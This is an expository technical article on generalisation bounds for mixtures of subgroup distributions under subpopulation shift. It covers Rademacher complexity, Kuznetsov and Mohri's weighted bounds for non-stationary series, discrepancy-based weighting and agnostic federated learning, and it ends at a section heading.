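# Learning bounds for mixtures of distributions, after Kuznetsov and Mohri, and their use against subpopulation shift

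## Subgroups, mixtures and generalisation bounds

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of subgroups, such as dialects, hospitals or types of customer, between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Average performance can fall even if no subgroup itself changes, because the subgroups on which the model does worse can become more common. Learning theorists represent the deployment distribution as a mixture of the subgroups' distributions, with weights unknown in advance, and study how well they can estimate performance on the mixture from a finite sample of each subgroup. Vitaly Kuznetsov and Mehryar Mohri gave bounds for weighted samples whose examples may come from different distributions. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) proved a bound that holds simultaneously for every mixture of a given set of subgroups. Both results build on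 an older bound for samples from a single distribution.

Speech recognition is one example. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports word error rates (errors per hundred words spoken) for four commercial systems. Google's rate was 16% for Caucasian American speakers and 26% for African American speakers. Apple's rates were 14% and 24%, while IBM's was 21% for both groups. If a company tests Google's system on recordings in which African American speakers supply a tenth of the words and Caucasian American speakers the rest, it will measure an error rate of 17%. A customer whose callers' words come equally from the two groups will see 21%, even though the system and its error rate for each group are the same.

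The example still applies to newer systems. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites an evaluation of 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 in which the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents did not reliably shrink. It also cites work on Irish in which training data balanced across dialects still gave unequal accuracy, so skewed data may not explain the whole gap. The mixture theory needs only the losses on each subgroup, whatever their cause.

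In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) used a simulation to isolate the effect of group proportions. They gave TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, labelled examples of which 45% came from each of two majority groups and 5% from each of two minority groups. The test data contained the four groups in equal proportions, and the distribution within each group stayed the same. Mean accuracy across the groups was about 66%, and accuracy on the worst group was about 31%.

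### Loss on a mixture

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y is the correct label. A hypothesis h is one candidate model, and the hypothesis class H is the set of candidates the learner may choose from, such as every setting of a neural network's weights. The loss ℓ(h(x), y) measures the error of one prediction, from 0 for a perfect prediction to a maximum of M. The expected loss of h on a distribution is its average loss over all the examples the distribution could produce, and its empirical loss is its average loss over the examples the learner has. There are p source distributions D_1, …, D_p, one for each subgroup. The learner has m_k examples from D_k, and m in total.

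Mixture weights λ are p non-negative numbers that sum to one. An example from the mixture D_λ is drawn from subgroup k's distribution, D_k, with probability λ_k. The set of all possible weights is the full simplex, which is a line segment for two subgroups and a tetrahedron for four. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) picture the tetrahedron with balanced data at the centre and data from a single subgroup at each corner. A developer who can rule out some weights works with a smaller mixture set Λ. The worst-mixture loss of h, which Mohri and colleagues call the agnostic loss, is its largest expected loss over the λ in Λ.

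Pooled training minimises the average loss over all m examples, which amounts to assuming that the target mixture has weights λ_k = m_k/m. This assumption looks poor in federated learning, where a central model learns from data that stay on people's phones, because whether a phone contributes can depend on whether it is charging or online. Mohri and colleagues imagine training data that come mainly from expensive phones, with 70% technical users and 30% others, when the split on most phones in circulation is 5% technical users and 95% others.

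Because a draw from D_λ is a draw from one of the subgroups, expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average. With L_k(h) for the expected loss of h on D_k and L_λ(h) for that on D_λ,

L_λ(h) = λ_1 L_1(h) + λ_2 L_2(h) + … + λ_p L_p(h).

A weighted average is largest when all the weight is on its largest term, so the worst mixture over the full simplex is a single subgroup. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, state the aim of learning under subpopulation shift both as the worst mixture and as the worst group, and note that the two are equivalent. This is convenient because it reduces an infinite family of targets to p of them. But it is also severe, because the developer must prepare for a population made up entirely of the worst-served subgroup, and such a population may never exist. A smaller Λ makes the requirement less severe. If African American speakers are certain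 to supply between 5% and 30% of the words, the worst mixture for Google's system has an error rate of 19% instead of 26%.

Kim and colleagues use the same linearity to show that, when the subgroup weights shift, the change in a fixed model's expected loss is the product of three numbers: the total variation distance between the old and new weights (half the sum of the absolute changes), the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup loss, and an alignment factor between −1 and 1 that is positive when weight moves towards the subgroups with higher loss. In the speech example, the distance is 0.4, the gap is 10 percentage points and the alignment factor is 1, so the error rises by 4 points, from 17% to 21%. If a model had equal loss on every subgroup, changing the proportions would not change its expected loss.

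That formula holds h fixed, but the training proportions also affect which h the learner picks. Kim and colleagues consider two subgroups in which a misleading feature points in opposite directions, and a learner that minimises pooled loss. As the first subgroup's share of the training data grows, the loss on the second minus the loss on the first never shrinks. The short proof uses only the fact that each model minimises pooled loss on its own training mix.

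Linearity requires a measure that averages over examples, which several popular measures, including F1, do not. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of that number and the number of errors. Suppose a subgroup of 100 people has 50 positives, and a model finds 40 of them and raises 10 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.80. In a second subgroup of 100, only two people are positive, and the model finds one of them and raises three false alarms, for an F1 of 0.33. The F1 on the two subgroups together is 0.77, well above the average of the two scores, 0.57.

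The F1 of a mixture stays between the lowest and highest F1 of its subgroups, but its balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, can fall below that of every subgroup. Suppose subgroup A has 10 positives in 100 examples, and the model gets every positive and half the negatives right. Subgroup B has 90 positives in 100, and the model gets half the positives and every negative right. Balanced accuracy is 0.75 in each subgroup. In an even mixture, the model gets 55 of 100 positives and 55 of 100 negatives right, so balanced accuracy is 0.55. Yang and colleagues reasonably report both F1 and balanced accuracy alongside plain accuracy in their benchmark, but good balanced accuracy on every subgroup does not guarantee good balanced accuracy on their mixtures.

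### Shifts that are not changes of proportion

All of this assumes that each D_k stays as it was in training. If a call centre takes on more customers from Atlanta, only λ changes, but if its existing customers move from landlines to car microphones, the D_k themselves change and the old subgroup losses no longer describe those customers. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) sets out a two-stage test for this kind of problem, which looks first for a subgroup with a large drop in performance and then for the variables whose shift might explain it. Whether a shift changes λ or the D_k depends partly on how one defines the subgroups. If calls from cars were a separate subgroup with its own training sample, the move to car microphones would be a change in λ.

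Bounds for mixtures of known sources do not cover a dialect with no recordings in the training data, because no choice of λ gives a mixture that includes it. Yang and colleagues class such cases as a type of subpopulation shift called attribute generalisation.

### Rademacher complexity

The subgroup losses L_k(h) are expected losses, but the learner sees only empirical ones. For a single h chosen before the data arrive, the empirical loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. But training searches H for a hypothesis that does well on the sample, and among enough candidates some will do well by chance. A useful guarantee therefore has to hold for every h in H simultaneously, and how loose it must be depends on how easily hypotheses in H can fit a sample by chance.

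Rademacher complexity measures this. Toss a fair coin for each example to get a random sign σ_i, either +1 or −1, and look for the function in the class whose values line up best with the signs. A rich class can match almost any pattern of signs, and a poor one cannot. Formally, let G be the set of functions g(x, y) = ℓ(h(x), y), one for each h in H. The empirical Rademacher complexity of G on a sample S = (z_1, …, z_m) is

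R̂_S(G) = E_σ [ sup over g in G of (1/m) Σ_i σ_i g(z_i) ],

where E_σ averages over the coin tosses and "sup" is the largest value attainable. Averaging over samples of size m as well gives the Rademacher complexity R_m(G). This is the version in a lecture by Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, take an absolute value inside and put a factor of 2 in front, so constants differ from paper to paper.

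A small case with two examples and three functions shows how it works. Function a has loss 1 on the first example and 0 on the second, function b has 0 and 1, and function c has 0 on both. There are four equally likely pairs of signs, and the table gives the best score for each.

| Signs | a alone | a and b | a, b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| +, − | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −, + | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
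| −, − | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

A class with a single function has complexity zero because the choice of function can't depend on the signs. Adding a fourth function with loss 1 on both examples would raise the average to 1/2, the maximum for losses between 0 and 1.

Matching the signs gets harder with more examples. Massart's lemma, proved in the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, implies that N functions with values between 0 and 1 have complexity at most √(2 log N / m) on m examples. For 1,000 functions and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.037.

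### The standard bound and its proof

Suppose the m examples are independent draws from one distribution D, and losses lie between 0 and M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every h in H satisfies

expected loss ≤ empirical loss + 2R_m(G) + M √(log(1/δ) / (2m)).

Mohri credits the theorem to Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002). A second version replaces R_m(G) with the empirical complexity, which the learner can in principle compute from the sample, but the last term of the bound is about three times as large. For M = 1, δ = 0.05 and the 1,000 candidates above, the theorem guarantees that expected loss exceeds empirical loss by at most 0.087 with 10,000 examples. With 500 examples, which is closer to what a developer might have from a rare subgroup, the margin is 0.39, too wide to be of much use.

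For models with two outputs, the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension d of H is the size of the largest set of points that H can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines in the plane. When the loss counts mistakes, the term 2R_m(G) is at most √(2d log(em/d) / m), so even an infinite class has a useful bound once m is much larger than d.

The proof bounds Φ(S), the largest amount by which the expected loss of any h in H exceeds its loss on the sample S. One step shows that Φ(S) is rarely far above its average, and the other shows that this average is at most 2R_m(G).

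The first step uses McDiarmid's inequality. If f is a function of m independent random variables, and changing the i-th variable alone changes f by at most c_i, then the probability that f exceeds its mean by t or more is at most exp(−2t² / Σ_i c_i²). Replacing one example changes an average over m examples, and therefore Φ, by at most M/m. With c_i = M/m, setting the exponential equal to δ and solving for t gives the last term of the bound.

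The second step, symmetrisation, introduces a second "ghost" sample z'_1, …, z'_m from the same distribution. Expected loss is the average of the ghost sample's empirical loss, so the average of Φ is at most the average, over both samples, of the largest value over g in G of (1/m) Σ_i (g(z'_i) − g(z_i)). Swapping z_i with z'_i flips the sign of the i-th difference but doesn't change the average, because the two have the same distribution. We can therefore put a random sign σ_i in front of every difference without changing the average. Splitting the sum into its ghost and real parts gives two terms, each at most R_m(G).

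*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) carries out both steps in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every inference by computer. It also states a condition that textbooks tend to leave implicit. When H is uncountable, the largest value over H may not be a well-behaved random variable. To ensure that it is, the proof assumes, among other things, that the loss varies continuously with the model's parameters.

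Neither step requires all m examples to come from the same distribution. McDiarmid's inequality requires only independence, and it allows a different c_i for each example. Symmetrisation swaps each z_i only with its own ghost, so the two must share a distribution, but different pairs may have different distributions. The argument therefore still holds when m_1 examples come from D_1, m_2 from D_2 and so on. However, the plain average over such a sample estimates the loss only on the mixture with weights m_k/m. To estimate the loss on a mixture with different weights λ, the learner has to weight each example from subgroup k by λ_k/m_k, and Kuznetsov and Mohri's bounds apply to this weighted sample.

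## Kuznetsov and Mohri's bound for weighted samples

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, set out to give guarantees for forecasting, where a forecaster sees a series of observations, such as exchange rates or temperatures, and chooses a hypothesis to predict the next one. The standard bound does not cover this problem, because the observations depend on one another and their distribution changes over time. Some past observations may also be more useful for prediction than others, so their bound allows the forecaster to weight them unequally. Subpopulation shift is simpler in one respect, because examples from separate subgroups are usually independent.

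### Mixing, and doing without it

In *Generalization Bounds for Time Series Prediction with Non-Stationary Processes* (2014), Kuznetsov and Mohri assumed that the series is mixing, which roughly means that the influence of the past fades. The β-mixing coefficient β(*a*) measures how much knowing the history changes the distribution of the series *a* or more steps ahead. It is a total variation distance averaged over histories, and a series is β-mixing if β(*a*) falls to zero as *a* grows.

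Kuznetsov and Mohri (2016) give the full proofs in *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes*. They cut the series into alternating odd and even blocks. Any two odd blocks have an even block between them, so if the blocks are long, the odd blocks are nearly independent of each other, and so are the even ones. They then apply McDiarmid's inequality to blocks instead of individual examples, which reduces the effective sample size. A series of 1,000 observations in blocks of 10 has 50 odd blocks and 50 even ones, and the confidence term of the bound shrinks with the number of blocks of each kind (50), not the number of observations (1,000). These bounds give every observation the same weight.

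The β-mixing bound concerns expected loss averaged over all the histories the series might have had, whereas a forecaster usually cares about the path-dependent loss, which is the expected loss given the observed history. Kuznetsov and Mohri show the difference with a series that depends on a single coin toss. Every observation is an input x_1 with label 1 if the coin lands heads, or another input x_2 with its own fixed label if it lands tails. A forecaster who has seen only x_1 can predict the next observation perfectly but knows nothing about the label of x_2. The averaged loss still includes mistakes on x_2, because tails was possible. For any learning algorithm, there is a series of this kind on which the averaged loss exceeds the best possible by at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/8, at arbitrarily large sample sizes. The series is not mixing, because every observation depends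 on the same toss. Learning with the averaged loss therefore needs some mixing condition, but the example doesn't show whether the path-dependent loss needs one too.

In *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-stationary Time Series* (2015), Kuznetsov and Mohri bounded the path-dependent loss for arbitrary weights, without assuming mixing. The 2018 paper is a longer treatment, and they published the theory in a journal in 2020 as *Discrepancy-Based Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-Stationary Time Series*. In their lecture slides, *Time Series Prediction*, they object that the mixing assumption often fails, for instance when there is a trend or a periodic signal, that nobody can test it, and that it does not involve the hypotheses or the loss.

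### The bound without mixing

Let Z_1, …, Z_m be the observations in order, each an input with its label, and let Z_{m+1} be the next one. Observation t has weight q_t. Write ℓ(h, Z_t) for the loss of h on Z_t, and e_t(h) for its expected loss on Z_t given everything before it. The discrepancy is

disc(q) = sup over h in H of [ e_{m+1}(h) − Σ_t q_t e_t(h) ],

the largest amount by which any hypothesis's expected loss on the target exceeds its weighted expected loss on the sample. The Euclidean norm of the weights is ‖q‖ = √(q_1² + … + q_m²). For weights chosen in advance and any α > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

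e_{m+1}(h) ≤ Σ_t q_t ℓ(h, Z_t) + disc(q) + 2α + M‖q‖ √(2 log(N_α/δ)).

N_α, the expected sequential covering number, is roughly the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the loss class G to within α. With equal weights, ‖q‖ is 1/√m, so 1/‖q‖² acts as an effective sample size. For 1,000 candidate hypotheses, N_α is at most 1,000 however small α is, so with M = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 equally weighted observations, the last term is 0.045. The standard Rademacher bound gave a larger margin of 0.087 for the same numbers, but only because it is loose for finite classes. Unlike the standard bound, this one is valid even when the observations depend on one another.

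The discrepancy depends on the hypotheses and the loss as well as on the distributions. In an example from Kuznetsov and Mohri, a walker on a ring of numbered places steps down with a fixed probability and otherwise up, and each hypothesis predicts a weighted average of the two neighbouring places. The error depends on which way the walker steps but not on where it stands. The discrepancy is therefore zero for any weights that sum to one, although the distribution of the walker's next place may be very different from that of its past places. If the step probabilities differ from place to place, equal weights generally leave a positive discrepancy. Putting all the weight on past steps from the walker's current place makes it zero again, which amounts to selecting the subgroup that matches the target.

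### How the proof works

The proof adds and subtracts Σ_t q_t e_t(h) to split the difference between target loss and weighted empirical loss into two parts. One part is at most disc(q). The other, Σ_t q_t (e_t(h) − ℓ(h, Z_t)), does not involve the target. It remains to show that the largest value of this sum over H rarely exceeds a threshold ε. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it does is at most e^(−sε) times the mean of exp(s × the largest value), for any s > 0.

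Because the data are dependent, Kuznetsov and Mohri now replace the ghost sample of the standard proof with a decoupled tangent sequence, in which Z'_t is a fresh draw from the distribution of Z_t given the real history Z_1, …, Z_{t−1}. The mean of ℓ(h, Z'_t) is then e_t(h), so by Jensen's inequality, replacing e_t(h) with ℓ(h, Z'_t) can only increase the mean of the exponential.

The next step is to introduce random signs. In a dependent series, swapping Z_t with Z'_t does more than flip the sign of one difference: it also changes the history on which all later observations depend. The proof therefore keeps track of both continuations in a binary tree. The root holds the pair Z_1, Z'_1. One branch continues with a pair drawn as if Z_1 had occurred and the other with a pair drawn as if Z'_1 had, and every later node branches in the same way. Coin tosses σ_1, …, σ_m pick a path down the tree.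 After the sum is split into its real and ghost halves, what remains is the mean of

exp( 2s sup over h of Σ_t σ_t q_t ℓ(h, z_t(σ)) ),

where z_t(σ) is the observation at step t of the path.

Because H may be infinite, the proof replaces its losses with a finite cover. The cover is a set of trees with a number at each node. For every h and every path, at least one of these trees stays within a total weighted distance α of h's losses along the path. N_α is the size of the smallest cover, averaged over the random trees. The replacement adds an error of at most α inside the sum, which becomes the 2α in the bound.

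For any one tree in the cover, the number c_t at step t depends only on earlier tosses, so σ_t is still a fair coin when its turn comes. Losses lie between 0 and M, and subtracting M/2 from all of them changes none of the differences, so we can take c_t to lie between −M/2 and M/2. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the mean of exp(2sσ_t q_t c_t) by exp(s²q_t²M²/2). Working back from the last toss to the first multiplies these factors into exp(s²M²‖q‖²/2), which is where the norm of q comes from. Summing over the cover and choosing the best s gives a probability of at most

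N_α exp( −(ε − 2α)² / (2M²‖q‖²) ),

and setting this equal to δ gives the theorem. The printed proof leaves out the subtraction of M/2. Without it, the 2 in the denominator would be an 8 and the last term of the bound would double.

### Why dependent data need trees

A class of functions can be much richer on a tree than on a fixed sample. Threshold functions, which are 0 below some point on a line and 1 from that point on, produce at most m + 1 different patterns of labels on m fixed inputs. But inputs can also depend on earlier labels, as in a binary search, where the first input is the middle of an interval and each later one is the middle of whichever half could still contain the threshold. Each of the 2^m possible label sequences then fits some threshold function. A learner could therefore fit even pure noise perfectly, and a complexity measure based on m + 1 patterns would not reflect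 this.

Sequential complexity measures, which Kuznetsov and Mohri take from Rakhlin and colleagues, do give one. The weighted sequential Rademacher complexity is

R^seq(G) = sup over trees z of E_σ [ sup over h of Σ_t σ_t q_t ℓ(h, z_t(σ)) ].

The worst-case covering number is computed on the worst possible tree, whereas the expected covering number N_α averages over trees that the series generates. The two can differ greatly. Kuznetsov and Mohri give the example of a series of zeros and ones that repeats its last value with probability 2/3. For threshold functions, the expected covering number is 2, but the worst-case number is at least 2^m, because the binary-search tree uses inputs that never occur in the series.

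Kuznetsov and Mohri also state the bound in terms of R^seq and work it out for kernel methods, which fit linear models to transformed inputs. For these methods, R^seq is at most a constant times ‖q‖ times a factor that grows with a power of log m. That factor is about 2,600 for 1,000 observations, so the bound guarantees nothing at that size. The bound is useful for showing which quantities a good choice of weights has to balance.

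When the examples are independent, the distribution at a node does not depend on the branch that led there, so the observations along a random path are an ordinary sample and ordinary Rademacher complexity is enough. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, had already proved a bound for independent examples whose distribution drifts. Their bound is the standard one plus the average discrepancy between each past distribution and the target. Their proof follows the standard one and extends easily to unequal weights. Replacing example t changes the weighted loss by at most q_t M, so the confidence term becomes M‖q‖ √(log(1/δ)/2).

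### From weighted samples to mixtures of subgroups

Suppose now that the target is the mixture D_λ and that each example from subgroup k has weight λ_k/m_k. The examples are independent, so e_t(h) is simply the subgroup loss L_k(h). The m_k examples from subgroup k contribute λ_k L_k(h) between them, and the total over subgroups is L_λ(h), the expected loss on the target. The discrepancy is therefore zero for every H, and

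‖q‖² = Σ_k m_k (λ_k/m_k)² = Σ_k λ_k²/m_k.

With 9,000 examples from one subgroup, 1,000 from another and a target mixture that weights the two subgroups equally, the effective sample size is 3,600. For 1,000 candidate hypotheses, the last term of the bound rises from 0.045, its value when all examples have equal weight, to 0.074.

The calculation fails if examples within a subgroup depend on one another. Suppose a subgroup's 1,000 recordings come from ten speakers. Given earlier recordings by the same speaker, the expected loss on a recording is that speaker's expected loss, not the subgroup's. The discrepancy then includes the difference between these ten people and the whole subgroup, and no reweighting of the recordings is guaranteed to remove that difference.

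Kuznetsov and Mohri's theorem holds for any series and any weights chosen in advance. They write about forecasting and don't state the bound for a mixture of subgroups, but it follows from their theorem as a special case. For independent samples, it also follows from Mohri and Muñoz Medina's proof once we add weights. Either way, the bound holds for one λ chosen before the data arrive. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh proved the theorem that covers every λ in Λ simultaneously. The older results of Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh concern combining models trained on separate sources.

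If the developer weights the sample for λ but the target turns out to have weights λ*, the discrepancy is the largest value over H of Σ_k (λ*_k − λ_k) L_k(h). By Kim and colleagues' formula, this is at most the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup loss times half the l1 distance ‖λ* − λ‖_1, the sum of the absolute differences. Since every loss lies between 0 and M,

disc(q) ≤ (M/2) ‖λ* − λ‖_1.

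Weighting for a 90:10 mixture when the target is 50:50 gives an l1 distance of 0.8 and a discrepancy of at most 0.4M. This limit is a worst case, and in the speech example the same change of proportions raised the error rate by only 4 percentage points. The discrepancy is determined by the hypothesis in H whose losses differ most between the subgroups, even if training would never select it.

### How much weight to give data from the wrong distribution

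The bound also helps with data that do not match the target but are plentiful. Suppose a developer has 900 old examples and 100 recent ones, the target is the recent distribution, and the discrepancy between old and recent is g. If the recent examples share a total weight w and the old ones share 1 − w, the discrepancy of the weighted sample is (1 − w)g. With all constants set to 1, the developer should minimise

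(1 − w)g + √( (1 − w)²/900 + w²/100 ).

| Gap g | Best w | Effective sample size | Sum at best w | Sum with equal weights (w = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 964 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 775 | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| 0.08 | 0.45 | 424 | 0.093 | 0.104 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.122 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.212 |

Once g reaches 0.1, the best choice is to drop the old data. This cut-off is 1/√100, where 100 is the number of recent examples, so adding more old data would not change it. The constants in the bound also affect the cut-off. With 1,000 candidates, the bound multiplies the norm by about 4.5, which raises the cut-off to 0.45. The best w at g = 0.2 is then 0.24, so the old data are worth keeping.

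The discrepancy can also make old data look less useful than they are. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) analyses a linear regression in which only the noise variance changes. The best predictor stays the same, so past data of every age help to find it. But the discrepancy equals the difference between the present variance and the weighted average of past ones, and if that difference is large, the bound favours discarding old observations. In their simulation, the variance climbs from 0.12 to 2.72 over 200 steps while the best prediction is always zero. Their alternative measure, oracle drift, is the extra loss on the target from using the best predictor for the weighted past instead of the target's own best predictor, and it is zero here. Their companion paper, *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026), gives bounds for mixing data in which the best weights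 likewise balance effective sample size against drift.

The better measure depends on the aim. A bound on the target loss has to include the extra noise because the noise raises the loss, but a rule for choosing training weights doesn't need to. Likewise, if one subgroup has noisier labels but the same model is best for every subgroup, increasing that subgroup's share raises the expected loss but is no reason to train differently.

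### Estimating the discrepancy

A forecaster cannot compute disc(q), because it involves an observation that has not happened yet. Kuznetsov and Mohri assume that the last s observations resemble the next one. Let u be the weights that give 1/s to each of these and nothing to the rest. Then

disc(q) ≤ sup over h of Σ_t (u_t − q_t) e_t(h) + disc(u).

The forecaster can estimate the first term by replacing the expected losses with the observed losses ℓ(h, Z_t). By the argument for the main theorem, this estimate is too low by at most 2α + M‖q − u‖ √(2 log(N_α/δ)). The forecaster must assume that the second term, disc(u), is small. A short window makes this assumption more plausible but the estimate noisier. If s = 20 and q is spread over thousands of observations, ‖q − u‖ is about 0.22, and with 1,000 candidates the guaranteed accuracy of the estimate is no better than M.

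Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since two series can share the same history and then diverge. Even slow, steady drift limits what a learner can achieve. Suppose that the examples are independent, each distribution differs from the next by at most Δ, and H has VC dimension d. A learner who trains on the last n examples has a sampling error of about √(d/n) and a drift error of about nΔ. The best n is about (d/Δ²)^(1/3), which gives a total error of about (dΔ)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, if d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the best window is 1,000 examples and the error is about 0.1, however long the series is. Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove this upper bound using the discrepancy to measure drift, and they cite Barve and Long's result that the rate is tight when drift is measured as an l1 distance between distributions. The learner has to know Δ to use the formula. *An Improved Algorithm for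 Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) mentions two later algorithms that work for families of functions and adapt to the drift.

Under pure subpopulation shift, only the p proportions have to be estimated. A developer can do this by counting subgroups in a sample of s deployment examples, without labelling them. The expected l1 error of the estimated proportions is at most √((p − 1)/s). For four subgroups and 300 examples this is 0.1, so reweighting to the estimated proportions leaves a discrepancy of at most 0.05M on average. The sample has to come from the population the model will serve, so last year's proportions are useful only if they have not changed much since.

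Kuznetsov and Mohri base a two-stage algorithm on this theory. The first stage finds weights q that minimise the estimated discrepancy, and the second trains a model on the weighted sample. They use kernel ridge regression, a regularised least-squares method, for the second stage. They mention adding a penalty on ‖q‖ to the first stage but leave it out. Without the penalty, the first stage does not favour a larger effective sample, because setting q = u already makes the estimated discrepancy zero. The estimate can also be negative when q favours periods so noisy that every hypothesis did badly in them, and minimising it would then favour those periods.

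In their experiments, they instead used a one-stage method, which chooses the weights and the model together and so also takes the weighted loss into account. They compared it with ARIMA, a standard family of forecasting models, on four artificial series of 3,000 points, using s = 20. In one series, the relation between successive values reversed abruptly and later reversed back. Mean squared error on that series was 0.0057 for ARIMA, 0.0037 for the new method with estimated discrepancies and 0.0031 with the true ones, so the method with estimated discrepancies achieved about three-quarters of the gain possible with the true ones. It achieved about a quarter of that gain when changes came at random times. On a stationary series, it had a higher error than ARIMA (0.0029 against 0.0026). It did significantly better than ARIMA on five of eight real series, including bitcoin and silver prices,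 and showed no significant difference on the other three.

Both algorithms choose q after seeing the data, which the main theorem does not allow. Kuznetsov and Mohri extend the kernel version of the bound to all q near some q* fixed in advance, but the extension adds a term of 4M‖q − q*‖_1. Once q differs from q* by an eighth of the weight, this term alone reaches M, and the extended bound is vacuous because no loss exceeds M.

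### Weighting untrusted sources

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, apply a similar trade-off to data of doubtful quality. Their learner has a small trusted sample from the target and further samples from sources that may be irrelevant or corrupt. Let source k have weight λ_k, and let d_k be the largest absolute gap, over H, between expected loss on source k and on the target. They prove that a model trained on the weighted sample does worse on the target than the best hypothesis in H by at most a complexity term plus

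2 Σ_k λ_k d_k + 6M √(log(4/δ)/2) √(Σ_k λ_k²/m_k).

The last square root is ‖q‖ again. Kuznetsov and Mohri proved this theorem, but they note that Zhang and colleagues had proved a similar one under stricter assumptions about the labels.

Their algorithm estimates each d_k by comparing source k with the trusted sample, then chooses λ to minimise Σ_k λ_k d_k + c √(Σ_k λ_k²/m_k), setting the constant c by cross-validation. The calculation with 900 old and 100 recent examples uses this objective with c = 1 and a discrepancy of zero for the recent data. For classification, they estimate d_k by flipping the labels in one of the two samples and training a classifier on both together. A classifier that does well on this task is right on one original sample and wrong on the other, so the discrepancy is large.

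In one experiment they classified reviews of 957 Amazon products as positive or negative, using 100 labelled reviews from each product. Each product in turn was the target. Mean error was 28.9% with their weights, 30.1% with the target's own reviews alone and 31.2% with all reviews pooled. They also corrupted image data in six ways for each of 85 classification tasks. With 30 of 59 sources corrupted, their method was significantly better than pooling in 370 of the 510 cases and never significantly worse. With all 59 corrupted, it matched training on the trusted sample alone, which is the best one could hope for.

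The method is less suited to subpopulation shift because it adds up a separate discrepancy for each source. Suppose the target is an even mixture of two subgroups. Each subgroup's discrepancy from the target is then half the discrepancy between the two subgroups, so Σ_k λ_k d_k is the same for every λ. Ignoring the trusted sample, the choice of λ therefore depends only on the square root, which is smallest when λ_k = m_k/m. With 9,000 examples from one subgroup and 1,000 from the other, the algorithm would choose weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which is the same as training on the pooled data. Kuznetsov and Mohri's discrepancy compares the target with the weighted sample as a whole, so it is zero at the correct weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

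## Deriving a bound for every mixture of subgroups

A bound for one λ fixed in advance is of limited use to a developer who does not know the target mixture. The worst mixture in Λ depends on the model and its losses, and therefore on the data. So Mohri and colleagues prove a bound that holds simultaneously for every h in H and every λ in Λ, which lets the developer choose both after looking at the sample. They adapt the standard proof to a single λ, then extend the result to all of Λ using a finite set of representative mixtures.

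Write L̂_k(h) for the average loss of h on the m_k examples from subgroup k, and L̂_λ(h) = λ_1 L̂_1(h) + … + λ_p L̂_p(h) for the weighted empirical loss. The complexity measure has to use the same weights. Let z_{k,i} be the i-th example from subgroup k, and give each example its own random sign σ_{k,i}. The weighted Rademacher complexity is

R_m(G, λ) = E [ sup over g in G of Σ_k (λ_k/m_k) Σ_i σ_{k,i} g(z_{k,i}) ],

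where E averages over both the samples and the signs. If λ_k = m_k/m, every example has weight 1/m, as in the ordinary definition.

Unequal weights tend to raise the complexity. Take the earlier class of three functions on two examples, with losses (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and suppose that each example is the whole sample from one subgroup. With equal weights, the complexity is 0.375. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the best scores for the four pairs of signs are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.475. The signs are easier to fit because the first example has most of the weight, so the second sign has little effect on the score.

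### A single mixture

Fix λ, and let Ψ(S) be the largest amount by which L_λ(h) exceeds L̂_λ(h) over all h in H. Replacing one example from subgroup k changes the weighted loss of every h, and therefore Ψ, by at most Mλ_k/m_k. Subgroup k has m_k examples, so by McDiarmid's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, Ψ exceeds its mean by at most M √( (log(1/δ)/2) Σ_k λ_k²/m_k ).

Symmetrisation bounds the mean as in the standard proof. Each example and its ghost come from the same subgroup and carry the same weight, so swapping them still only flips the sign of one difference, and the mean of Ψ is at most 2R_m(G, λ). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

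L_λ(h) ≤ L̂_λ(h) + 2R_m(G, λ) + M √( (log(1/δ)/2) Σ_k λ_k²/m_k ).

In their preprint, Mohri and colleagues include the factor of 2 in the theorem but omit it from the last line of the proof. The factor is necessary. Suppose that no single example has positive probability, and that for every finite set of examples G contains a function with loss 0 on that set and M everywhere else. For any sample, some hypothesis then has an empirical loss of 0 and an expected loss of M, so Ψ is always M. The function that best matches the signs has loss M on the examples with positive signs and 0 on the others. Its average score is M/2, so the mean of Ψ is exactly twice the complexity.

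*Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (2021) gives the same derivation but includes the 2. It then replaces R_m(G, λ) with its empirical version, which raises the confidence term to 3M √(log(4/δ)/2) √(Σ_k λ_k²/m_k).

### Skewness

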